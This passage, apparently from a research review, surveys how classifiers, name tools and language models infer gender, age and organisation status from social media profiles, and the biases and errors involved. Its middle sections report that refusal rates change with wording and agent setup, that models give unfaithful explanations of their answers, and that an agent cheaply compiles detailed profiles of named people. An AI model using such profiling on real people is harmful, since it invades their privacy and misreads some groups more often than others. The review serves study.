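| Flemish | Combined rules, with tweets and accounts followed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| American | OpenAI's GPT models, with the same profile fields as M3 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

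The first two rows come from Lupo and colleagues. They aren't a test of profiles alone, because XLM had tweets, M3 had pictures, and neither had display names. Without tweets, XLM was worse than M3 at predicting the Italian users' ages. The German result is still impressive because Lupo and colleagues had trained XLM for the task only on Italian users.

They also combined XLM and M3 by averaging their probabilities, giving more weight to the model with the better score. This raised gender accuracy on the Italian users from 88.1% to 91.9%, so M3's picture network evidently added information that wasn't in the tweets. For age, the combination did no better than XLM alone on macro-F1.

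In Flanders, Tonglet and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their method and M3 in inferring gender. For age, their method had a higher macro-F1 than M3 but the same accuracy. M3 was better at ranking users from young to old, with a rank correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.49, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The better method for age therefore depends on whether a researcher cares more about finding people in the rare age brackets or about not placing people several brackets away from their true age.

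The American comparison, by Yang and colleagues, is the closest to a like-for-like test because both methods used names, biographies and pictures. It covers only 263 users and three age brackets, none of them for people aged 18 or under. Even so, the general-purpose models did much better on age, without any training for this task.

Some researchers now use language models instead of a dedicated classifier. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), two small models that run on the researchers' own computers, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral, each receive a person's Twitter biography and up to 20 recent posts. The person gets a label only if both models give the same answer. If the models disagree, they receive more posts, for up to three rounds. If they still disagree, the label is "unknown".

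## Large language models that read profiles

A researcher who wants different age brackets would have to retrain M3, but only has to change the instructions for a large language model. The language model has learned about names, jobs and faces from its general training, so it can attempt the task without labelled profiles.

Some researchers collect the profile fields themselves and pass them to a large language model. Others give only a handle to a model that can browse the web, and leave it to find the account. A browsing model may read the person's posts or find nothing, so its results can't show how much a profile reveals without posts.

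### Instructions in place of training data

Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's models instructions that listed the profile fields and the permitted answers. They told the models to reason step by step about the evidence, answer "unknown" if it was weak, and state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Writing a paragraph of instructions like this takes much less skill than training a classifier, and running it is cheap. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 in total to run two commercial models on roughly 40,000 names each, which is less than a tenth of a cent per name. Processing biographies and pictures would cost more.

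General training also helps with languages. A model trained on Slovenian text can interpret "Babica, vrtnarka" without the dictionary and co-training that M3 needed. However, older models gave uneven results. Lupo and colleagues tested two models that they hadn't trained for the task on the biographies and tweets of German users. Flan-T5, a freely available model, got gender right for 87.4% of users, more than M3 or their own trained classifier. GPT-3.5 got it right for 72.2%, less than the 78.9% they would have got by always giving the most common answer.

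Some researchers still train their own models. Bijary and colleagues considered sorting profile pictures by how well they matched captions such as "a photo of a woman", which needs no labelled pictures. They decided that profile pictures were too varied for this and trained a classifier on 160,000 of them, although they don't report how much better it was. Researchers who use a model without training it still need some labelled accounts to measure how often it is wrong.

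### When the model receives the profile

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Demographic Inference with Large Multimodal Models* (2024) describes one of the first attempts to infer age, gender and race with models that accept both pictures and text. The model first lists what is visible in a picture, then infers these traits from the list.

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test on social media profiles. They started with only the names of 263 American users of X and added more evidence in stages:

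| Evidence | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy (six brackets) | Average age error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display name and handle | 94% | 35% | 10.0 years |
| Biography added | 94% | 44% | 8.6 years |
| One tweet added | 95% | 51% | 7.1 years |
| Two more tweets added | 97% | 52% | 6.9 years |
| Profile picture added | 98% | 58% | 5.5 years |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right for 56% of users on gender and 24% on age. The names alone therefore revealed a lot about gender and a little about age. Adding biographies did not improve accuracy on gender but did on age, probably because of phrases such as "college student" and "retired engineer".

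The last row is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues changed models. They used GPT-5 for text but switched to GPT-4o when they added pictures because, according to the paper, GPT-5's programming interface didn't accept images at the time. The six-point rise in age accuracy, about 16 people, could come from the pictures, the change of model or both.

The comparison with M3 included pictures too, so the OpenAI model that outperformed M3, with an age accuracy of 66% against M3's 51%, was probably also GPT-4o.

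All these scores probably overstate how well the models perform, because the sample contained no ambiguous profiles and the annotators judged gender from much the same cues as the models did.

Biographies also make models agree more often, though models that agree can both be wrong. In *Polarization by Default*, the two small models that labelled Twitter users gave the same answer 79% of the time when they had biographies as well as posts, and 70% of the time with posts alone.

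There appears to be no published test of how well any model newer than GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, infers gender and age from whole profiles. Researchers have tested newer models on names and faces separately. Recent benchmarks that use social media accounts cover other characteristics. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on occupations and interests, and *SocialPersona* (2026) excludes demographic attributes by design. There also seems to be no test of how well large language models tell organisations from people using the profile alone. Newer models may well be better at both tasks.

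### When the model receives only a handle

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, tested three web-browsing models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and Llama-3-8B-Web, a small open model.

The researchers first created 48 accounts on X, one for each combination of four age groups, two genders, two political orientations and three levels of socioeconomic status. GPT-4o wrote 30 tweets for each account and produced the biographies and profile pictures. A third of the accounts had both a biography and a picture, a third only a biography, and a third only a picture. Research assistants posted the tweets over 15 days while the accounts were private, then made the accounts public for 24 hours so the models could find them. X suspended 21 of the accounts, mostly after they became public, which left 27.

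The researchers also used the real accounts of 1,384 people who had shared their handles in a 2018 survey and stated their age and gender. They ran only the two OpenAI models on these accounts.

| Accounts | Model | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy (four groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GPT-4o | 93% | 45% |
| Synthetic | o3 | 93% | 31% |
| Synthetic | Llama-3-8B-Web | 41% | 24% |
| Survey | GPT-4o | 78% | 72% |
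| Survey | o3 | 79% | 90% |

(An accuracy of 31% is impossible with 27 accounts but possible with 29. The published figures may therefore include two other accounts that the researchers tried, the first author's own and Elon Musk's.)

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that gender was the easiest attribute to infer, which is true of the OpenAI models on the synthetic accounts. In the survey, o3 was right about age more often than gender, but the age groups made that easy. One group covers ages 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33. A program that always answered "25 to 64" would therefore have done well, while one that always answered "woman" would have been right only about 55% of the time.

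The wording of the request also made a large difference. The researchers tried three wordings, each with either the handle or a link to the profile, and o3's gender accuracy on the survey accounts ranged from 59% to 79%. The table uses a combination that did well on these same accounts, so results may be worse on new ones.

### What the suspended accounts show

These scores don't measure what the models could infer from a profile alone. The models were instructed to judge each person by their tweets, and all three could retrieve posts and replies as well as biographies and pictures.

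Only names and pictures were visible for the suspended accounts, but the models' gender accuracy on them was not significantly different from their accuracy on the surviving accounts. Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the models rely mainly on names to identify gender.

This is plausible, and it fits the results from Yang and colleagues, but 21 accounts are too few to show that accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a model was right about 25 of the 27 surviving accounts and only 15 of the 21 suspended ones. Its accuracy would have fallen from 93% to 71%, yet the difference would not be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

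X suspended all 16 accounts that had no biography, so the researchers also couldn't measure how much biographies helped. All three models inferred gender more accurately for accounts with a picture than for those without one, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

The age results suggest that the models made little use of the tweets even when they could read them. Accounts in the youngest group mentioned spelling tests and a gold star from a teacher, and accounts in the oldest group mentioned grandchildren and retirement. Anyone who read these tweets could easily have guessed most of the ages, but GPT-4o got fewer than half right.

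### Agents that keep searching

A browsing chatbot may make only a few searches before it answers. An agent can continue for much longer and use what it finds to decide where to look next. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts from a person's full name and main affiliation. It works in a loop:

1. It writes search queries based on what it already knows.
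2. It scores the short extracts in the search results and discards those that look irrelevant or repetitive.
3. It reads the remaining pages and examines their pictures.
4. It adds, corrects or deletes facts in the person's profile, then looks for gaps to fill in the next round.

The researchers tested the agent on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts about each person, of which 93% were correct. Human experts found 15, all correct. The agent cost less than $3 per person.

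Scholars have unusually detailed public records, so the agent would probably find less about most people. It also started from a real name, which many handles don't reveal. But if an agent traced @marlene_k71 to a choir newsletter that gave her age, it wouldn't have to guess her age from her profile.

### How often models refuse

None of the three models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested refused to infer anyone's gender or age. Other studies have found many refusals, but the refusal rate depends heavily on how people use the model. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for information about their volunteers, it refused 70% of requests without web search and none with search and extended reasoning. It refused every request in Google's "deep research" mode, but only 3% as part of the researchers' own agent. A refusal in one product is therefore poor evidence that the underlying model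 won't do the task.

The wording of a request also affects whether a model answers. Pipal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of voters in North Carolina from their names. It refused for 21% of them and answered "unknown" for another 29%. Adding the voter's county, which should make the task easier, reduced the share of voters it labelled from 54% to 31%. With one version of the request, it refused for 99% of names. The researchers suggest that the model refuses more often when the request seems to be about an identifiable person. Wordings that reduced refusals also made the answers less accurate.

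Refusal rates for photographs vary with the model and the person pictured. *VISTA* (2026) reports that Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49% to 65% of requests about a person, depending on the person's ethnic group, and Qwen2-VL refused 35% to 51%. Both refused most often when the person was Asian. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused no more than 2.2% of requests for any group.

Models refuse requests about some characteristics more often than others. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), Gemini and GPT refused more than 90% of requests to choose which of two people in photographs was more likely to be gay. However, they often complied with requests to edit a photograph to make someone look "gay" or "straight".

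A model that doesn't refuse may still guess when it should answer "unknown". *DAIQ* (2025) found that 18 models often inferred people's demographics from neutral questions with no real clues. Instructing the models to abstain when unsure greatly reduced this.

### Whether the explanations are true

M3 returns only probabilities, while a language model can also write a reason for its answer. In an example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 received a display name and a handle. Its stated reason was that the handle contained no clue, the first name was overwhelmingly female, and the name's popularity since the late 1990s suggested someone aged 18 to 34. Its answer gave the narrower bracket of 25 to 34, with a single confidence of 0.75 for age, gender and race together. With names alone, GPT-5 got all three right for only 23% of users, so researchers shouldn't treat the 0.75 as the probability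 that all three answers are correct.

A sensible explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Alizadeh and colleagues asked a Mistral model about X accounts, and most of its answers were wrong. When they asked it to explain a choice, it replied that it couldn't open individual accounts.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. Researchers can look for both by changing the evidence. Suppose a model places Marlene in the over-40 bracket and cites the words "retired" and "grandchildren". If removing the picture of the grey-haired person changes the model's answer, the explanation was incomplete. If removing the two words doesn't change the answer, the explanation may have been unsound,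 though the picture alone could also have been enough for the model to reach that answer.

Tests of this kind on other tasks have found models giving misleading reasons. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned more than $50,000, citing their occupation. When the researchers changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced, the prediction reversed, although the explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. This was one of the worst examples, and the paper argues that explanations generally help predict what a model will do. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic, and cites earlier work in which models often gave stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature behind the stereotype.

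However, explanations can sometimes expose a stereotype. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined 600 explanations of guesses based on long chat histories and found that the model treated technical topics as a sign that the user was a man.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of their own answers. One reason is that a model may answer the same request differently each time, so a new answer after the evidence is altered doesn't prove that the evidence mattered. Repeating each request would help to separate random variation from the effect of the altered evidence. This may be a small problem for simple questions about names, since Claude Haiku gave the same label every time when Pipal and colleagues repeated 200 names.

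No published study appears to have tested explanations in this way on social media profiles. Yang and colleagues came close by adding the fields in stages and asking for reasons each time, but they report only how accuracy changed.

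## How accurate the guesses are, and who is misread

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of profile classifiers against labels from annotators, or from people who happen to state their gender or age. Both sources favour accounts that are easy to classify. Few of the accuracy figures come from asking account holders directly.

### What the labels measure

M3's test in 32 languages used annotators' impressions. Wang and colleagues measured how well the three annotators of each profile agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

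alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Average agreement between annotators was 0.81 for gender, 0.57 for age and about 0.75 for organisation status. This means they disagreed about gender 19% as often as they would by chance, and about age 43% as often. Because the annotators saw the same four fields and still disagreed this much about age, some of M3's apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the labels. Annotators can also agree and be wrong, for instance if a man uses his wife's photograph and writes nothing about himself.

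Wang and colleagues started with at most 6,400 profiles and kept the 4,732 on which at least two annotators agreed. The dropped profiles include those that people found hardest, so the test does not measure how M3 would do on them. Liu and Ruths, who labelled Twitter accounts in 2013, lost many more. They showed paid annotators the profile pictures of 50,000 random users and obtained a gender for only 12,681, according to Mueller and Stumme.

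M3's other labels came mainly from people who state their gender or age. Such labels are usually correct. Lupo and colleagues checked samples of their own labels by hand and judged more than 99% of the gender labels and 94% to 97% of the age labels correct. But the people who have labels aren't typical. In *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016), most of the test users were either young, because young people reveal their age more often, or old, because the researchers had included people who called themselves grandparents or retired. Users aged 25 to 44 were scarce, and their ages were hard to predict.

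The best kind of label depends on the research question. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of a study of whether journals reject more papers by people with East Asian names. An editor who discriminates reacts to the name, so the right label is a stranger's impression of it. To study how many women use a platform, researchers need to know what the users would say about themselves.

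### Checks against self-reports

Mueller, Wood-Doughty and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism*, used a neural network that guesses gender from display names. They first tested it on Twitter users who had reported their gender in a survey:

| Gender | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 90.9% | 83.2% |
| Men | 71.4% | 83.5% |

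The network correctly labelled about 83% of both women and men, but its precision was much lower for men because the survey contained about two women for every man. That ratio follows from the four figures if the network labelled everyone. Of 200 women and 100 men, it would label about 34 women and 83 men "man", so only 71% of those labels would be right. With equal numbers of women and men, precision would be about 83% for both.

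Two larger tests used people's real names. Lockhart and colleagues surveyed 19,924 authors of social science papers and compared their answers with the guesses of four tools, including a version of M3 that received only names. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three tools on 11,999 marathon runners whose gender appeared in the official results. The next table shows one tool from each study, alongside the two tests on Twitter users.

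| Study | Evidence | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Display names on Twitter | about 83% |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, o3 | Twitter handles, with web browsing | 79% |
| Lockhart and colleagues, Genderize.io | Names on academic papers | 95% |
| Sebo and colleagues, NamSor | Names in marathon results | 95% |

The Twitter results are more than ten points lower, probably in part because people use nicknames and jokes as display names. A name tool reported to be 95% accurate is therefore likely to be less accurate on social media. The samples also aren't random. Only 14% of the authors Lockhart and colleagues contacted replied, and people who give researchers their Twitter handle may differ from those who don't.

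### Language and the origin of names

M3's scores for gender and organisation status were similar in most languages, but its age scores ranged from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh. It isn't clear whether these are F1 scores or accuracies, because Wang and colleagues call them F1 scores in the text but plot accuracy in the chart. If they are accuracies, chance could move each by about 0.07 in either direction, given roughly 150 profiles per language, which is far too little to explain the gap between the lowest and highest age scores.

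A lack of training data in smaller languages doesn't explain it well either. Welsh is at the top, while English and Spanish, for which the researchers had written pattern rules, both appear to be near the bottom, judging by the chart's order. The mix of ages may matter more, since a language whose users are nearly all over 40 is easier to classify than one whose users are spread across the age brackets. The quality of the labels may also vary, since annotators found age difficult to judge.

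For names, the largest differences are between regions. Sebo and colleagues found these error rates when they gave the tools no information about nationality:

| Tool | European runners | Asian runners | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 0.4% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Genderize.io | 2.4% | 17.3% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| Gender API | 2.4% | 18.6% | 12.1% | 4.7% |

(The regional figures count the few unclassified names as errors.)

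Supplying each runner's nationality improved the guesses of Genderize.io and Gender API a little and those of NamSor hardly at all. Part of the difficulty is that Chinese names lose information about gender when written in Latin letters, and knowing the nationality doesn't restore it.

In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, Genderize.io was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men (roughly 7% against 2%). For Chinese authors, the rates were 43% for women and 13% for men. The direction of the bias also varies between groups. Women made up 88% of the Vietnamese authors whom the tool got wrong but only 46% of the Japanese ones, so a researcher can't correct the results by adding the same percentage of women to every group.

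Some tests hide these differences because people with difficult names never receive a label. *Inferring gender from first names* describes a test on people who run cancer trials. The researchers couldn't establish the gender of 18% of them, and hyphenated Asian names made up 44% of that group, compared with 4% of those whose gender was known. The paper therefore describes its accuracy figures as probably a "best-case scenario".

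### Skin tone

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested face software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software misclassified the gender of 20.8% to 34.7% of women with darker skin, but at most 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Differences in picture quality between countries didn't fully explain this, because the pattern was similar among South African members alone. The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance, so this study, too, compared the software's guesses with other people's impressions.

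Wang and colleagues tested M3 on the same collection and printed its scores next to the earlier ones for Microsoft and Face++, but the two papers use the same terms for different measures. "Positive predictive value" normally means precision, and "true positive rate" normally means recall. *Gender Shades* reports recall under the first term and precision under the second.

The portraits include about 271 women and 318 men with darker skin, and the published "positive predictive values" for Face++ are 65.5% for the women and 99.3% for the men. If these are the shares of each group that Face++ classified correctly, it labelled 177 of the women and 2 of the men as women. Its precision for that label would then be 177 ÷ 179, or 99%, which matches the published "true positive rate" of 98.8%.

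M3's scores follow the normal definitions. The table puts the same measures side by side:

| Measure and group | Microsoft | Face++ | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, darker-skinned women | 79.2% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Recall, darker-skinned men | 94.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Recall, lighter-skinned women | 98.3% | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| Recall, lighter-skinned men | 100% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Precision, darker-skinned women | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
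| Precision, darker-skinned men | 83.7% | 76.6% | 89.3% |

M3 was better than Microsoft and Face++ at recognising women with darker skin, although it still labelled 14% of them "man". M3 wrongly appears to be the worst in the published "true positive rates", at 86.0% compared with 92.1% for Microsoft and 98.8% for Face++.

M3 almost never misread men with darker skin. It labelled about one of them "woman", while it labelled about 38 darker-skinned women "man". Wang and colleagues say that M3 is least accurate on darker-skinned men, but this is true only of precision, the share of "man" labels that are correct, which the 38 mislabelled women lower. *Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?*, a reanalysis of the original audit, finds a similar pattern in the commercial software. The software predicted more men than there were, so its "man" labels were usually less reliable than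 its "woman" labels, even though dark-skinned women had the highest error rates.

The commercial results date from 2017 and M3's from 2019, so they don't show how well current software works. They also come from official portraits, which are usually clearer than profile pictures.

### Trans and non-binary people

A tool that can answer only "woman" or "man" is wrong about every non-binary person it labels, however much training data it has.

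Genderize.io gave the wrong gender for 57% of the 97 transgender people in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, but 92% of those errors concerned people who were also non-binary. The published percentages imply that about 46 of the transgender people were men or women, and that the tool was wrong about roughly four of them. This error rate of about one in ten is twice the rate for the whole survey, but four people are too few for a reliable estimate.

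The tool also mislabelled 9% of women who had changed their first name, compared with 1% of men who had. The error rate was higher for people with disabilities too, partly because non-binary people in the survey were more likely to report a disability. Among people who weren't transgender, those with a disability were still 60% more likely to be mislabelled, and Lockhart and colleagues don't know why.

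Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, asked 1,523 X users about the gender the platform had assigned them. X was wrong more often about women and LGBTQ+ users. Since X bases its guesses on activity as well as profiles, the survey doesn't show which of the two caused the errors. Only about 47 respondents gave their gender as non-binary and 11 as transgender, so the survey is better evidence about LGBTQ+ users as a whole than about either group.

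*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that guessing people's characteristics from their names is unreliable and ethically doubtful. Three of the paper's authors are trans and say that popular tools probably can't interpret their names. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* recommends asking people their gender, but accepts that this isn't feasible in large studies of historical records.

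### Accounts that post little

Profile-based methods suit accounts with few posts only if those accounts have informative profiles, and most tests can't show whether they do. Many of M3's labelled users had written a biography that revealed their gender or age. Lupo and colleagues tested their classifiers on Italian users who all had a profile picture and averaged 274 tweets each. Alizadeh and colleagues wanted to examine the Twitter accounts of 1,901 survey participants, but only 1,384 still had an accessible account under the same handle, and the abandoned accounts were probably among those that posted less.

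The Italian test shows that M3 guesses poorly when a profile is nearly empty. Given only biographies, it was hardly better at gender than always answering "man". It got age right for only 16.4% of users, compared with 46.8% for always answering "40 or over".

About 54% of these users had no biography, so M3 had very little information about them. If it had labelled them all "40 or over", the most common answer, those labels alone would probably have been correct for about a quarter of the whole sample. The age result is too low for that, so M3 must have put many of them in younger brackets. A study that includes many bare profiles could therefore make a platform's users look younger than they are.

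The claim that profile-based inference suits accounts with few posts is reasonable for gender, because most of these accounts have a display name and that is often enough to infer gender. The claim is weak for age, because a display name is much less useful for inferring it.

Language models might have the same problem. On Alizadeh and colleagues' synthetic accounts, which had little activity, OpenAI's models inferred women's ages less accurately than men's, and the small Llama model never labelled a user as a woman. Most of these differences disappeared on the survey accounts, although o3 still identified men more accurately than women. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased against accounts with minimal activity. The evidence is thin, because the two sets of accounts differed in many other ways, and GPT-4o inferred gender more accurately on the synthetic ones. A direct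 test would compare frequent and infrequent posters on the same platform, but nobody appears to have published one for profile-based methods.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 accounts each an 80% probability of belonging to a woman, about 800 of them do.

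A classifier can be calibrated for one group and not for another. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of a name list in which 77% of people called Leslie are women. They also report that women make up 83% of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender, but 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Suppose that the name list contains equal numbers of women and men. The probability for a Leslie in each section then follows from Bayes' rule:

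odds of being a woman = (women ÷ men in the section) × (0.77 ÷ 0.23)

The odds are therefore about 16 to 1 (94%) in the first section and 1.6 to 1 (62%) in the second. A tool that reports 77% for both understates the probability for the first and overstates it for the second.

The same problem affects M3, because Wang and colleagues balanced the classes in its training data. If M3's probabilities are correct for equal numbers of people and organisations, then on a platform where one account in ten belongs to an organisation, an account with an M3 score of 75% for being an organisation has only a 25% chance of being one.

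Discarding uncertain answers reduces mistakes but can leave many people unclassified. When Sebo and colleagues accepted only NamSor's answers with at least 90% confidence, the share of wrong labels fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. This avoided about 475 mistakes but left about 2,500 runners unclassified, including some 2,000 whom NamSor had classified correctly. The loss of coverage was smaller for the Italian Twitter users. With an 80% threshold for gender, Lupo and colleagues raised F1 by about three points and lost just over 10% of users.

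A high confidence threshold excludes some groups more than others. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's software gave scores close to 1 for faces with lighter skin, but from about 0.75 to 1 for women with darker skin. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore exclude some of those women and almost nobody with lighter skin. With names, a high threshold is likely to exclude many people from China. The remaining labels also aren't equally reliable. Lockhart and colleagues repeated their analysis with a threshold of 99%, and the large differences between groups remained. Labels can still be wrong when confidence is very high, as when software labels a non-binary person called Emily a woman because of their name.

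### Group averages and individual decisions

Mistakes can partly cancel out when researchers only want a total. If software labels ten women "man" and ten men "woman", its count of each gender is still right. Researchers can also correct a total if they know the error rates:

true share of women = (share labelled "woman" − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of women whom the software labels "woman", and *b* is the share of men whom it labels "woman". In the #MeToo study, Mueller and colleagues classified 53% of users as women. Their survey test gives 0.832 for *a* and 0.165 for *b*, so the corrected share is about 55%. An error rate of 17% for individuals changed the total by only two points. The correction assumes that the software made mistakes at the same rates on #MeToo users as in the survey.

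Totals can be much less accurate within a subgroup. If Genderize.io classified 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men with the error rates that Lockhart and colleagues found, it would label 57 of the women and 13 of the men "woman", so women would appear to make up 35% of the group instead of half. A study of whether journals treat Chinese women worse than Chinese men would have an even bigger problem, because a third of the people in its "male" group would be women. Lockhart and colleagues therefore recommend using name-based guesses only for totals, and checking them against a survey of the population being studied.

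Errors can't be averaged out when the guess is about one person. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a name tool will label a man called Leslie "woman" every time. If an online forum for women used Genderize.io to check applicants' real names, it would turn away 43% of Chinese women and let in 13% of Chinese men, at the rates in the survey.

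## What researchers, advertisers and platforms use the guesses for

A wrong guess matters much more in some uses than in others. An advertiser who shows lipstick to the wrong person wastes little money, but a platform that mistakes a 40-year-old woman for a schoolgirl may lock her out after two hours of use each day.

### Correcting a sample

Many of the studies described so far used the guesses to find out who takes part in something, such as the #MeToo campaign. Researchers can also use them to correct for people missing from a sample, through a method from opinion polling called post-stratification. They sort the sample into groups, such as age brackets, then weight each group to match its share of the population.

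Suppose that 1,000 Twitter users in a town have given their views on a new bus lane, with these invented results:

| Group | Users | Share of users | Share of the town | Support the bus lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 800 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 40 or over | 200 | 20% | 60% | 30% |

Among the users, support is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. Weighted by the town's real age mix, it is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, which is less than a majority.

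The census gives the town's age mix, but the researcher also needs to know which users are 40 or over, and mistakes about this can undo much of the correction. Suppose the software puts one in five of the younger users in the older group and makes no other mistakes. The older group then contains 360 users, 160 of whom are really under 40. Support in that group appears to be 43%, and the corrected estimate rises from 42% to 50%. Such mistakes are a realistic worry, given M3's record on age.

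Even with perfect labels, the method assumes that older people on Twitter hold the same views as older people who aren't. In the example, each older user counts three times as much as in the raw sample. If those 200 people hold unusual views for their age, the correction magnifies the error they introduce.

### Counting Europe's population from Twitter

Wang and colleagues tested a related correction by using Twitter to estimate how many people live in each small region of 30 European countries. The census already provides these figures, so the estimates can be checked against it. The researchers identified 3.2 million users in a 10% sample of tweets, inferred where each one lived from their connections to other users, and classified them with M3.

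The correction depends on each group's inclusion probability, which is the share of its members who are on Twitter. If the probabilities are known, then

residents of a region = sum over all groups of (users in the group ÷ inclusion probability of the group)

Suppose 10% of people under 40 and 2% of older people use Twitter. A region with 300 younger users and 50 older ones would have 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500 residents. A region with 50 younger users and 300 older ones would have 500 + 15,000 = 15,500. Both have 350 users, so a method that only counts users would estimate the same population for both.

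Wang and colleagues didn't know the real probabilities, so they estimated them with a regression fitted to the census, allowing the estimates to differ between countries. To test the result, they left out one region at a time and predicted its population from the others.

| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Number of users | 88% |
| Number of users by age alone, or by gender alone | about 60% |
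| Number of users by age and gender together | 54% |
| The same, with census counts for each age and gender group | 33% |
| The previous model, for a country it had not seen | 81% |

Inferred age and gender clearly helped. The fall from 54% to 33% is harder to interpret, because the last model also used logarithms and let the inclusion probability vary between regions of a country. Wang and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effects of the logarithms and the extra census data. The census dated from 2011 and the tweets from 2015 and 2016, and this gap probably added some error to every model.

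The 81% shows how much the correction depends on local knowledge. M3 can classify users in a new country, but researchers need reliable population figures for at least some of that country's regions to work out how popular Twitter is there.

Removing organisations made no statistically significant difference to the average error. Most regions had very few of them, although they could cause large errors in big cities.

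M3's mistakes matter less in this test than in the bus-lane example. If M3 puts the same share of older users in too young a bracket everywhere, the regression will adjust the inclusion probabilities to compensate. Applying census shares directly to M3's labels doesn't compensate for this error. The test also concerns only the number of people, so it doesn't show that the same correction would produce accurate estimates of their opinions.

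### Advertising and audience reports

Twitter began letting advertisers target users by gender in October 2012, although it didn't ask users for their gender. Underwood (2012), a Twitter product manager, explained that the company inferred gender from public information such as profile names and the accounts people followed. Her example was a beauty brand that wants to advertise cosmetics to women without paying to reach men.

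Underwood reports that a panel of human testers found Twitter's gender predictions "more than 90 percent accurate", but this figure measures only agreement with the testers' judgments. Twitter left out users whose gender it couldn't predict reliably, and Underwood doesn't say what share of users remained.

According to *Geo, gender, language, and age targeting*, an X help page for advertisers, X now takes the genders that some users have entered in their profiles and extends them to other users by "account likeness". The page doesn't explain this term, so it isn't clear whether X still uses names. For age, X starts with the birth dates that some users provide and infers other users' ages from evidence such as their interests and the accounts they follow.

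X gives no accuracy figures on this page. Advertisers outside Japan can choose from 21 overlapping age ranges, many of them wide enough to include both a person's real age and a wrong guess. Nobody will notice the mistake if X guesses that a 50-year-old woman is 35 and the advertiser has chosen 25 to 54, because she will still see the advert.

Twitter has also defended these inferences on the grounds that without them, people "would have a harder time finding content that interested them", according to a company statement quoted by Inverse. Inverse objects that this relies on gendered expectations of people's habits. Companies can also use the guesses to exclude groups from seeing an advert, as Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues point out, and this exclusion matters more for job adverts than for lipstick adverts.

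Companies outside the platforms can't see everything that X can, so some rely more on the public profile. Audiense sells reports on groups of X users, a service often called audience analysis or social listening. Its methods, which it describes in Audiense's *Demographics Tab of Insights Report*, are close to the simplest ones that researchers use:

- **Gender:** Audiense looks up the display name in a database of first names. The answer can be male, female or, for names like Alex, "undetermined".
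- **Organisation status:** If the name is in the database, Audiense treats the account as an individual. If it isn't, the account is "more likely" to be a brand or organisation.
- **Age:** Software estimates age from the profile picture if it shows a single recognisable face. If the picture stays the same for a year, Audiense adds a year to the person's age.

The rule for organisations would probably classify "Big Daddy C" as a company and a catering firm called "Marlene K." as a woman. The rule for age keeps estimates up to date, but it also preserves any initial mistake. If someone joins with a photograph taken ten years earlier, their estimated age will stay about ten years too low until they change the photograph. Audiense itself warns that people use pictures of celebrities and of their own children.

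Audiense states that it can classify the gender of more than 95% of the profiles in its system. This figure measures coverage rather than accuracy, and it is much higher than in the tests by Mueller and Stumme, where about half of the accounts had no name on even a large international list. The two groups of accounts may be very different, and Audiense may be counting "undetermined" as a classification.

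The reports may still be useful to customers because they compare an audience with a baseline. If the method underestimates everyone's age by five years, the difference between the two groups will still be roughly right. The comparison will be misleading if the errors differ between the groups, for example because one contains many more people with Chinese names.

### Looking for teenagers who say they are adults

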